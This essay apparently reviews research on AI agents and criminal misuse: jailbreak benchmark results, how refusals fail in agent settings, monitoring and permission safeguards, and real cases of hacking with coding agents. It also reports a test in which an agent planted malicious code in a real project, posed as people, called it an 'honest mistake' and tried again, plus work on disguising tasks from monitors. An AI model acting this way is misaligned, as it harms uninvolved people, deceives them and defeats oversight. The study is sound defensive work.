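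The retraining only partly worked. On the sequences used in retraining, the model's median perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts what comes next, fell from 3.61 to 2.44. On similar sequences it had not seen, median perplexity fell only from 3.60 to 3.09, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Righetti and colleagues believe the altered model poses little danger because other public models already outperform it at the relevant tasks.

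Righetti and colleagues point out that the comparison with Black's several weeks is also unfair to him, because Lukosiute had training code that was unpublished when he did his work. She was also an experienced engineer, and nobody attempted the same job without an agent. But the transcripts show the agent doing the hard parts without a jailbreak. Evo 2's safeguard depended on retraining being difficult, so an agent that makes retraining easy weakens that safeguard without giving the user any secret information.

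### Physical stages

An agent that can only operate a computer cannot physically handle chemicals. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a biological attack still requires someone to obtain materials, access specialised equipment and use tacit knowledge.

Suppose the fifth stage of the chain is physical and succeeds only 1% of the time. The agent still makes each attempt about ten times as likely to succeed, but the chance rises from 0.06% to only 0.7%, and it can't exceed 1% however good the agent becomes at the other four stages. The number of attempts is also unlikely to grow much, since each one uses up materials and the person's time.

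The argument is therefore strongest for crimes committed entirely online and weaker for bombs, because an agent might do the research and planning but a person has to build the device. This could change if laboratories become more automated, which Righetti and colleagues think may happen.

Some obstacles that aren't physical, such as a lack of data, are just as hard to overcome. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein structure model, cost about $1 million, while collecting the public data it learned from took decades and cost about $12 billion. Even an agent that writes excellent code can't produce data like that.

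An agent's average ability is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Raising the success rate at one stage from 90% to 99% makes the whole attempt only 1.1 times as likely to succeed, whereas raising it from 10% to 90% makes the attempt nine times as likely to succeed. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) accordingly recommends identifying the bottlenecks in real attacks and testing whether AI can overcome them.

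### Errors that add up

Agents make mistakes, and a long task gives them more chances to make a fatal one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data on software and research tasks roughly fitted a simple rule, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, as measured by how long a human would need. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

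(1/2)^(*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the length of task it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, *h* was 59 minutes. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the model would complete a two-hour task about a quarter of the time. For 99% reliability, the task could be only about one-seventieth as long as *h*, or less than a minute.

Ord later changed his mind, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk of failure probably falls as an agent gets further into a task. A common way to represent this is to raise *t*/*h* to a power *k* below 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites estimates of *k* between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. With *k* at 0.7, an agent would complete a task ten times as long as *h* about 3% of the time, compared with 0.1% under the original rule.

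Zhao also shows that we can't tell from these curves whether the risk of failure falls during a task. Some tasks are easier than others of the same length, and the successes on very long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. That flattens the curve even if the risk within each task is constant or rising. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same opening steps. An agent that manages each stage of a crime 90% of the time in isolation may therefore do worse when it has to do all four in one job. If it managed each stage only 80% of the time, the 33% in the example would fall to about 20%.

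However, compounding errors hold back honest users more than criminals. A company can't use an agent that ruins half its accounts, but a fraudster may be content with one success in fifty if failures have few consequences. A person can also check the work between stages and restart the agent. When Lukosiute had to relaunch the machine, her agent lost its record of earlier work and then failed to remove a faulty sequence it had already found once, but the project still went ahead.

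Agents are also getting better. In METR's earlier data, the length of tasks that agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still fast and had become harder to measure.

### What monitors can see

A long task leaves a longer record for a monitor to check. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that deciding whether an account with hundreds of queries has broken the rules is much easier than judging each query as it arrives. If a monitor had an independent 10% chance of noticing something wrong at each action, it would catch 41% of users after five actions and 88% after twenty.

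The safeguards are in effect a sixth stage that the attacker has to get through. If they stop nine in ten attempts, the agent's 33% falls to 3.3%, almost the same as what the person could achieve alone. But the attacker would still have time to try again, and someone with a working universal jailbreak might get through the sixth stage every time. That is why Clymer and colleagues' safety case first estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and then calculates the uplift that remains.

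Monitoring fails if every action looks innocent. In one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, an attacker uses AI to collect personal details from social media, choose targets and write each of them a persuasive email, all of which marketing departments also do. Only the attacker's code, which is never shown to the model, connects these steps to stolen passwords.

Agents change this example in the defenders' favour, because an attacker who hands more of the crime to one agent reveals more of the plan to its developer. Attackers can hide the plan by dividing the stages among several accounts or companies, but then they have to coordinate the stages themselves and save less labour. They can avoid exposing the plan to a developer altogether by using an open-weight model.

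### Agents on the defenders' side

Defenders can also use agents to find and repair flaws in their own systems before anyone attacks, and they have fuller access to those systems than an outsider does. A repair can also work against every attacker at once. In the example, a defence that cut the agent's success rate at one stage from 90% to 30% would reduce successful attacks by two-thirds, no matter how many people were trying.

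Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to help a great deal, as it did with earlier automated tools, but they don't expect a smooth transition. When computer worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended now. Attackers can also start using a new model at once, while a hospital has to find the money, test the software and change how its staff work.

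### Protecting society outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be downstream of the model, where attackers try to use its output. Email filters and browser warnings stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. For biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. Righetti and colleagues also want more of these physical checks, because an agent that can rewrite software can't easily get round them. They would keep safeguards on the models as well.

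In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this "resilience" with nonproliferation, or keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and open-weight models soon catch up. Restrictions would have to become steadily harsher to keep working, and they would mostly burden people who had done nothing wrong. They recall that the first draft of the 1995 bill on bomb-making instructions would have made it a crime to post any such information online, whatever the purpose.

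Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about where most of the protection has to come from, but their argument is stronger for phishing emails than for bomb-making instructions, which a model can recognise with much less context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to their earlier essay, argues that some measures belong in the model and others elsewhere, and that a blanket rule doesn't help anyone choose. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that refusals make misuse harder for casual attackers.

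Resilience also can't protect anyone until it has been built. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record of building it, because doing so takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Safeguards on the best models allow more time for that work, and the extra time matters more if agents make later attacks cheaper and more frequent.

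## Experiments with jailbroken agents

An agent reduces a criminal's work only if it accepts a harmful task and can finish it. To test both, researchers give an agent a harmful task that takes several steps, usually with simulated tools, such as an email program that doesn't send anything. They record whether the agent refused and, separately, how much of the task it completed competently.

*SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, distinguishes three kinds of experiment. In misuse tests, which are the closest to jailbreaking, the user openly asks for something harmful. Injection tests use prompt injections. In the third kind, the user makes an innocent request that leads to harm in the particular situation.

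### The first tests, in 2024

Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 harmful tasks for *AgentHarm* in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and terrorism, and expanded them to 440 by varying the detail and hints in each. Every task needs two to eight tools, often in a particular order. In one, the agent must find a seller of forged passports and email an order. The websites and email program are short pieces of code that return prepared replies.

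The main measure is a harm score. For the passport task, a program checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. Agents get partial credit for meeting some of the conditions. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), a later study that used the same test, notes that a run can look successful and still lose points because the checks are narrow. The second measure is the refusal rate. A separate judge reads all the agent's messages to detect refusals, since some agents refuse only after using several tools.

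The researchers made each request directly and then repeated it with a single fixed jailbreak, which they had adapted slightly from one for chatbots.

| Model | Harm score, asked directly | Refused, asked directly | Harm score, jailbroken | Refused, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.4% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
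| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% | 91.2% | 4.3% | 92.0% |

Mistral's model rarely refused requests even without a jailbreak, and the jailbreak made no real difference to the largest Llama model. The other three models had refused about half or more of the requests, and the jailbreak eliminated most of those refusals.

Jailbroken agents also stayed competent. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a harmless version of each task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.0% on the harmless versions and 81.9% on the harmful tasks it accepted when jailbroken, so there was almost no jailbreak tax. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks a model accepts may be easier than those it refuses. Without a jailbreak, Claude accepted only about 15% of the harmful tasks but scored 91% on those.

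In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (2024), Kumar, Lau and colleagues tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them when controlling a web browser. The version published in 2025, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, describes 100 harmful requests, each written for both a chatbot and a browser agent. For example, a request to draft a fraudulent email became a task to write and send one. The researchers used imitation websites for 77 of the tasks and watched the agents during the other 23, which needed the real internet.

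GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and 74% when it had a browser. When people reworded the requests that the agent still refused, the total rose to 98%. Claude 3 Opus resisted these attacks best, attempting 11% of the browser tasks when asked directly and 41% after the researchers had tried four kinds of attack. These figures count attempts, whether or not the agent succeeded, so they can't be compared directly with harm scores.

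Andriushchenko and colleagues found a smaller gap between chat and agent refusals when they wrote chat versions of some of their tasks. GPT-4o refused 73% of the requests in chat and 50% as an agent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%. Under the jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap grew, with 73% refused in chat and 29.5% as an agent, but Claude 3 Haiku refused more often as an agent than in chat. The gap is common, but its size depends heavily on the model and the test.

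### Real computers and phones

Later researchers replaced the imitation tools with real systems. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a command line and the system password on an isolated computer. The 52 main tasks included disabling security software and stealing credentials. A program then inspected the computer to see whether the agent had completed the task.

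Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, ran agents on a physical phone with ordinary commercial apps. A reviewer had to approve each action, and recorded but blocked any final step that would have harmed someone, such as posting an abusive comment. Neither team used a jailbreak for the results in the table.

| Test | Model | Harmful tasks completed | Refused |
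|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, command line | GPT-5 | 42% | 56% |
| | Claude 4 Sonnet | 54% | 44% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 2% |
| Sun and colleagues, phone | GPT-5.4 | 6% | 76% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 14% |
| | Seed-2.0-Pro (ByteDance) | 78% | 20% |
| | AutoGLM-Phone (open-weight) | 96% | 0% |
| | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open-weight) | 78% | 0% |

The most encouraging result in Sun and colleagues' experiment was that GPT-5.4 completed only three of the 50 tasks. The other four agents completed 84.5% on average, which brought the average for all five to 68.8%. As with chatbots, how often an agent refuses seems to depend a great deal on its developer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so their current agents may behave differently.

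Tian and colleagues also conclude that newer models are riskier as agents, but their command-line results are weak evidence for this. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 47 of the 52 tasks, three more than its predecessor, but Claude 4 Sonnet completed three fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The phone results need caution for a different reason. Sun and colleagues, at Fudan University in China, defined misuse as breaking any of six laws and regulations. About 12% of their original examples fall under "social polarization", which includes posts that argue against marriage or show off wealth. Many developers would not train a model to refuse requests for such posts.

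The researchers also asked for materials for a bomb, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ordered and paid for them. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history to get a prescription from an online doctor, then bought a product that could be used to make a poison. These purchases got past whatever checks the sellers had. GAO's testers had stopped before obtaining any materials, so their experiment did not cover this stage.

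But the researchers could have bought the same things faster themselves. A person took 78 seconds per task on average, while the commercial agents took between 204 and 320. Saving someone a minute of shopping adds little to a bomb plot that needs one order, but it matters more for fraud and harassment, which people repeat thousands of times. GUI-Owl runs on a single consumer graphics card and took 58 seconds per task. At its success rate on the phone, it would complete about 48 tasks an hour without human labor, roughly as many as a person could.

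*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) summarises research that found a similar gap between chat and action in coding agents, where jailbreaks succeeded 1.6 times as often on average as they did against the model alone. The success rate reached about 75% when the agent worked on programs with many files. However, at most a third of the resulting programs ran without changes, so many successful jailbreaks produced code that needed repair.

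### Why refusals transfer poorly

The most common explanation is that this is another case of mismatched generalisation. Developers train models to refuse mainly in conversations, but an agent receives a request along with web pages, lists of permitted actions and a record of what it has already done. This input differs from the chats in its safety training.

Kumar and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the gap, long inputs and access to tools. They put a web page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request, which made only Gemini 1.5 noticeably more compliant. They also gave models imitation tools without a browser, and the models refused about as often as before. Neither factor alone can explain most of the gap. The researchers suspect that the combination is unfamiliar to the models, but they didn't test this by training a model on agent tasks.

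Sun and colleagues found that an agent may recognise that an instruction is harmful and still not refuse it. GUI-Owl identified 69% of the misuse instructions as harmful when it only had to judge them, but refused none when asked to carry them out. The parts of the network associated with safety were much less active during agent tasks. Strengthening them restored some refusals, which suggests that the model already had some of the knowledge it needed to refuse.

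A second explanation is that each step can look innocent. One attempt to log in to an account is normal, but an agent that keeps guessing someone else's password is breaking in. On Sun and colleagues' first-step test, Seed-2.0-Pro refused 11.5% of requests for harassment and abuse but 2.8% of those for fraud, where the agent often just has to send an ordinary-looking message. In an example from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an openly harmful instruction but complied with an innocent version of the task in which the harm appeared only along the way.

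The third explanation is that agent software mixes instructions with other text. Chiang, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (2025) by adding the parts of a web agent to GPT-4o one at a time. They made each of ten harmful requests three times.

| Set-up | Clear refusals |
|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 100% |
| User's request also placed among the developer's standing instructions | 93% |
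| Model also chooses its actions one at a time | 73% |
| Model also sees web pages and its own past actions | 53% |

When the model planned all its actions at once, the refusal rate was 83% instead of 73%. That fits the idea that a model notices harm more easily when it sees the whole task. But with 30 runs per set-up, the first drop in the table is a difference of only two runs, and the three runs of each request probably gave similar results. The experiment is better evidence that several parts of the software contribute than of how much each contributes.

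Agents can also mistake outside text for instructions. *RiOSWorld* (2025) describes a test in which the user asks an agent to read notes that mix harmful instructions with ordinary content. Most agents failed to tell the two apart. This is closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking, but both problems get worse when a model can't tell whose instructions it should follow.

Agent software can also push a model to continue. Tian and colleagues gave their agent standing instructions to reply only with commands or a few set codes, and not to give up easily. A refusal would break those rules, much as it would in Wei and colleagues' jailbreaks. Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 4% of a set of common harmful requests as a chatbot and 21% as an agent. Some of that increase may come from the instructions rather than from access to a computer.

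A single refusal may not end an agent's task. Kumar and colleagues and Chiang and colleagues both saw agents write that they couldn't help and then carry on. In a chat, a refusal usually ends the exchange, but agent software may prompt the model for its next action. If a model refused 90% of the time at each step, independently, it would refuse ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Software that stopped at the first clear refusal would prevent the agent from carrying on, but it would also abandon some harmless tasks.

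### The jailbreak tax on agents

The jailbroken agents in *AgentHarm* lost little accuracy, but their tasks were fairly easy. Zhu and colleagues found that strong models answer single questions almost as well under a jailbreak as without one. They also ran a preliminary test on harder agent tasks, giving 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Claude Opus 4.6 without refusal training. The agent could use tools, pass work to other agents and combine the results.

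The model scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks, a subset of those in the main study, reduced that score by 40% on average, to about 35%. On single questions, the same model's average losses were between 8% and 15%.

Errors accumulating over many steps could produce a loss of this size. If a jailbreak lowered an agent's success rate at each of ten steps from 95% to 90%, its chance of completing the task would fall from about 60% to 35%. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure errors at each step, so this is only a possible explanation.

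Having to hide from a monitor probably made the tasks harder too. Five of the nine jailbreaks disguise the text of a request. At first, the agent worked out what the request meant and then did everything else in plain language, which a monitor could easily read. The researchers therefore tried to get it to disguise all of its work, but only partly succeeded. Depending on the jailbreak, between 27.5% and 76.5% of the agent's messages stayed disguised on average.

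This offers some reassurance about attackers who have to hide a long job from the company running the model, since they may have to choose between an agent that works well and one that stays hidden. But because so much of the work was still readable, the 40% figure doesn't show how well a fully undetected agent would perform.

The average may overstate what a careful attacker would lose, because the losses ranged from 1.7% to 76% and such an attacker would look for a jailbreak near the bottom of that range. One method that had barely affected single answers did much worse with agents, apparently because its text interfered with the agent's instructions. Zhu and colleagues expect that an attacker would adapt it. An attacker could also try again. If 35% were the chance of completing a task, two independent attempts would give about a 58% chance of at least one success, almost the same as one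 attempt without a jailbreak. The result is no reason to worry less about open-weight models, whose users don't need a jailbreak and can avoid the monitor.

### Permissions and confirmation

Safeguards can limit what an agent does as well as what it says. The simplest is to give an agent only the permissions it needs. For example, an agent that can read a calendar but not spend money can't order anything, even if a user persuades it to try.

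Tian and colleagues gave their agents the system password because many real users do, and they argue that useful agents often need such access. This is true of agents that set up computers but not of agents that book restaurants. Chiang and colleagues cite two stricter designs. One has a separate program enforce rules on every action, and the other separates planning from execution and filters untrusted text. The second design should help more against injected instructions than against a user who intends harm.

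None of these experiments compared the same agent with and without permission limits. The closest evidence is Tian and colleagues' tests of agents that used a screen and mouse instead of a command line. GPT-5's completion rate fell from 42% to 21% and Llama 3.3's from 65% to 17%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 90% to 88%. The agents had lost a convenient tool rather than a permission, and the most capable agent hardly needed it. Limits that only make harmful actions awkward will probably protect less as agents improve.

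Another safeguard is to require confirmation before an action that is hard to undo, such as making a payment, deleting files or sending a message. This can stop an agent's mistakes and some injected instructions, because the user can notice them first. It does little against misuse if the person confirming the action also asked for it. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the reviewer could block a harmful message because, unlike a criminal using an agent, the reviewer didn't want it sent.

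For confirmation to prevent misuse, it has to come from someone other than the attacker, such as an employer, a bank or the shop receiving the order, and happen where the attacker can't switch it off. Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker runs the software that carries out the agent's actions, even when a company runs the model. Such an attacker could delete a confirmation step from that software, but not from a bank's payment system.

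A simpler measure is to tell the agent to refuse malicious requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues added a short instruction to do this and repeated their jailbreak. GPT-4o's harm score fell from 72.7% to 9.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 68.7% to 29.4%, but Mistral Large 2's score barely changed. The researchers had designed the jailbreak before adding the instruction, and they warn that an attacker might find one that works better against the instruction. The comparison also covers only harmful tasks, so it doesn't show how many harmless tasks the instruction would make the agent refuse.

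### Reviewing the whole task

If the harm is spread over many steps, a monitor needs to see more than one of them. Tian and colleagues had language models watch the agents and judge whether each task was malicious. On average, the monitors caught 77% of the malicious tasks. They did worse on computer tasks than on common harmful requests, where a single answer usually reveals what the user wants.

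The monitors usually caught more when they could read the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning as well as its commands. For example, copying a folder of pictures looks like an ordinary backup unless the monitor can read in the agent's reasoning that it means to do this secretly. The researchers also tried a method from Anthropic that summarises each interaction and then combines the summaries into a report on the whole pattern. This improved detection by up to 13%, with a larger gain for the stronger monitor.

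A monitor that misses 23% of malicious tasks can still be useful against persistent criminals, because each task they attempt is another chance to detect them. But some attackers may need only one task to go undetected, so monitoring is a better defence against mass fraud than against a single purchase for a bomb.

The 77% figure covers only malicious tasks, so it doesn't show how often the monitor wrongly flags honest ones. If one task in a thousand is malicious and the monitor flags 5% of the honest ones, more than 98% of its alarms will be false. A company could hardly close an account after every alarm, but it could hold back a payment or a mass mailing until an employee had read the task history.

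## Agents misused in the real world

By the summer of 2025, criminals were using agents against real victims. Nearly all the documented cases are computer crimes, where criminals can use an agent at every stage, from choosing a target to demanding money. The earliest reports came from Anthropic, which found the attackers among its own users.

### Extortion with a coding agent

A hacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the victims included health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The hacker demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

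According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), besides writing code, Claude searched for vulnerable systems, helped break into them, and chose which data to copy. It also used stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each victim, then wrote the ransom notes. In an interview that OODA Loop quoted, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that a single person could now do what might once have taken a team.

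Klein was talking about people who are already sophisticated attackers, so the case is better evidence that agents save skilled criminals labour than that they turn beginners into hackers. Two other cases from the same report are more relevant to beginners. In one, someone used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it to other criminals. In the other, North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote technical jobs under false identities. Anthropic judged that these people depended on Claude for work they couldn't do themselves. That is plausible, but Anthropic was relying on its impression of their conversations, and nobody tested what they could do without Claude.

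### The espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently. The attackers had deceived Claude by claiming to be a cybersecurity firm testing defences.

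Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers chose the targets and made a few important decisions themselves, such as whether to go from exploring a network to attacking it. Claude did most of the work between those decisions, faster than any human team could. The attackers broke into only a handful of their targets.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work. It also presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

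Outside researchers doubted how much of this was new. Dan Tentler, who founded a security company, asked why attackers could get a model to cooperate so reliably when everyone else got refusals and invented answers. *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), an Ars Technica article, quoted him and compared the AI tools to hacking software that people have used for decades. Other critics complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let defenders look for the same group and check the account.

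Tentler's objection is weaker than it sounds, because Claude was not all that reliable for the attackers. It invented results for them too, and most of the targets kept the attackers out. The comparison with older software is harder to answer. If Claude really did 80% to 90% of the work, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations. But attackers already had programs that do nearly all the work of a search, such as those that scan a million addresses, and Claude mostly used ordinary security tools that anyone can get. Nobody knows how many organisations the same group could have broken into with those tools and no model, so the uplift can't be measured.

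Anthropic also has an interest in how the case is seen, because a report like this makes its model look powerful and its investigators competent. But the report also reveals that the model's refusals failed. A company is unlikely to invent a case that embarrasses it, but it might exaggerate how novel the case was.

### Attacks in 2026

A year later, hackers were still getting round models' safeguards by presenting their work as authorised security testing. The security company CrowdStrike found four previously unreported hacking groups that had used Claude or DeepSeek's open-weight models in attacks between May and August 2026, often under this pretext, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which cites WIRED.

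Developers will find this hard to fix because security firms attack their clients' systems with permission, and a model cannot easily check whether a client has agreed.

CrowdStrike's findings are useful partly because the company makes neither model, although it sells protection against hackers. Security firms can also investigate from the victim's side, which lets them find attackers who use open-weight models.

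There is little other evidence about the trend. Malpedia, a German research institute's catalogue of malicious software, links *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) to one group and Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse to 37. Most of that difference could reflect the reports' scope, since the earlier one was about a single campaign. OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that malicious users were mostly adding AI to their existing methods to work faster and weren't gaining new offensive abilities from its models, but models have improved a great deal since then.

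Companies also report only the attackers they catch, probably the less careful ones, so no one can tell from the known cases how common agent-run crime is or how often it succeeds.

### Why these cases may not carry over to bombs

None of these attacks involved a physical weapon. Computer crime suits agents unusually well because mistakes are quick to detect. For example, an agent can test a stolen password immediately, and the attacker loses only a few seconds if it fails. The espionage group could therefore get some use out of a model that invented results.

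Mistakes with explosives or biological materials have far worse consequences than mistakes in hacking, and a person still has to do the physical work. So even when an agent saves a hacker most of the work, it may not save a bomb-maker nearly as much.

### Restricting who can use a model

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, because it considered the model too good at hacking for general release. The organisations were to use it in a programme called Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in important software.

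The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model on individual hacking problems and on simulated attacks that take many steps. Its *Updates on AISI's work* describes continued improvement on the individual problems and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks. The improvement on simulated attacks is more worrying because real attacks also take many steps.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws. Attackers can benefit from better exploitation without finding new flaws, because they can use ones that are already public and that many organisations have been slow to repair.

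Restricting one model only delays wider access. By about the start of May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. In the summer, the institute found that two open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months. If the trend continued and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of it, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after April 2026, or by about the middle of 2027. This extrapolation is rough because the two estimates use different tests.

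On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. This inconveniences an honest user less than a refusal would, because a wrongly flagged question still gets an answer. An attacker whose request is flagged also gets an answer, but only from the weaker model.

Anthropic reserved Claude Mythos 5, a sibling of Fable 5, for invited users. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it comes without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5. Anthropic decides in advance whom to trust with Mythos 5, and those users can then do security work without interruption. With Fable 5, it has to judge from the conversation, where a false claim to be a tester may be convincing. Neither method prevents an authorised user's agent from going further than the user intended.

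### An attack nobody asked for

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 and six other models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the models to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people.

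The institute counted 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

In the most serious run, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. Mythos 5 first tried permitted approaches, which failed. It then found that a machine in the exercise contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and decided to plant malicious software in a project there so that the machine might download it. The project belonged to real developers who had nothing to do with the test.

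Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code as a proposed improvement and emailed the project's maintainers while posing as a person. A member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. In response, Mythos 5 used another fake identity to vouch for the change. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it also passed the problem off as an "honest mistake" and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainers never accepted it, and the run ended only when Mythos 5 used up its text allowance.

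The institute found no evidence of real-world harm in its investigations, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. Its security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour.

The mistake in the instructions only partly explains this behavior. An agent may try more extreme methods when a task is nearly impossible, but Mythos 5 behaved similarly in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly.

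No one had jailbroken Mythos 5 or asked it to attack a real project, so it had no prohibited request to refuse. The test also ran the model without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic believes Fable 5's safeguards would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

### Early and late warnings

Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it had simply been mistaken, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) by replaying the run with simulated tools. They started just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

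When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly after about four such edits, it usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 edits. They then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

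Anthropic's replays show that editing the model's reasoning had much more effect before the attack began than after. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 5% of replays with a similar edit, compared with 2% without one. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of momentum.

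The two sets of results are consistent, because Järviniemi and colleagues added their evidence when the model was already about to strike. This suggests that defenders gain much more from setting a clear limit at the start of a task than from correcting the model halfway through. But the two teams also changed different text, so timing may not explain all of the difference.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 used a form of "motivated reasoning". For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers keep such files too. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, whereas an unbiased reasoner would sometimes make mistakes in the other direction.

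The espionage group had to give Claude a false story that made the work look acceptable, but in the UK test Mythos 5 made one up on its own. Such a story can also mislead a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues point to an earlier incident in which false reasoning would probably have kept Anthropic's monitor from flagging Mythos 5.

### Similar incidents and newer models

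The UK test was one of several such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four others in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four. A wider search of about 481 million found no others as serious. In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also pointed to incidents involving models from OpenAI and Meta.

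Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, again with cyber classifiers off, to find out how common the behaviour is. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
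| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
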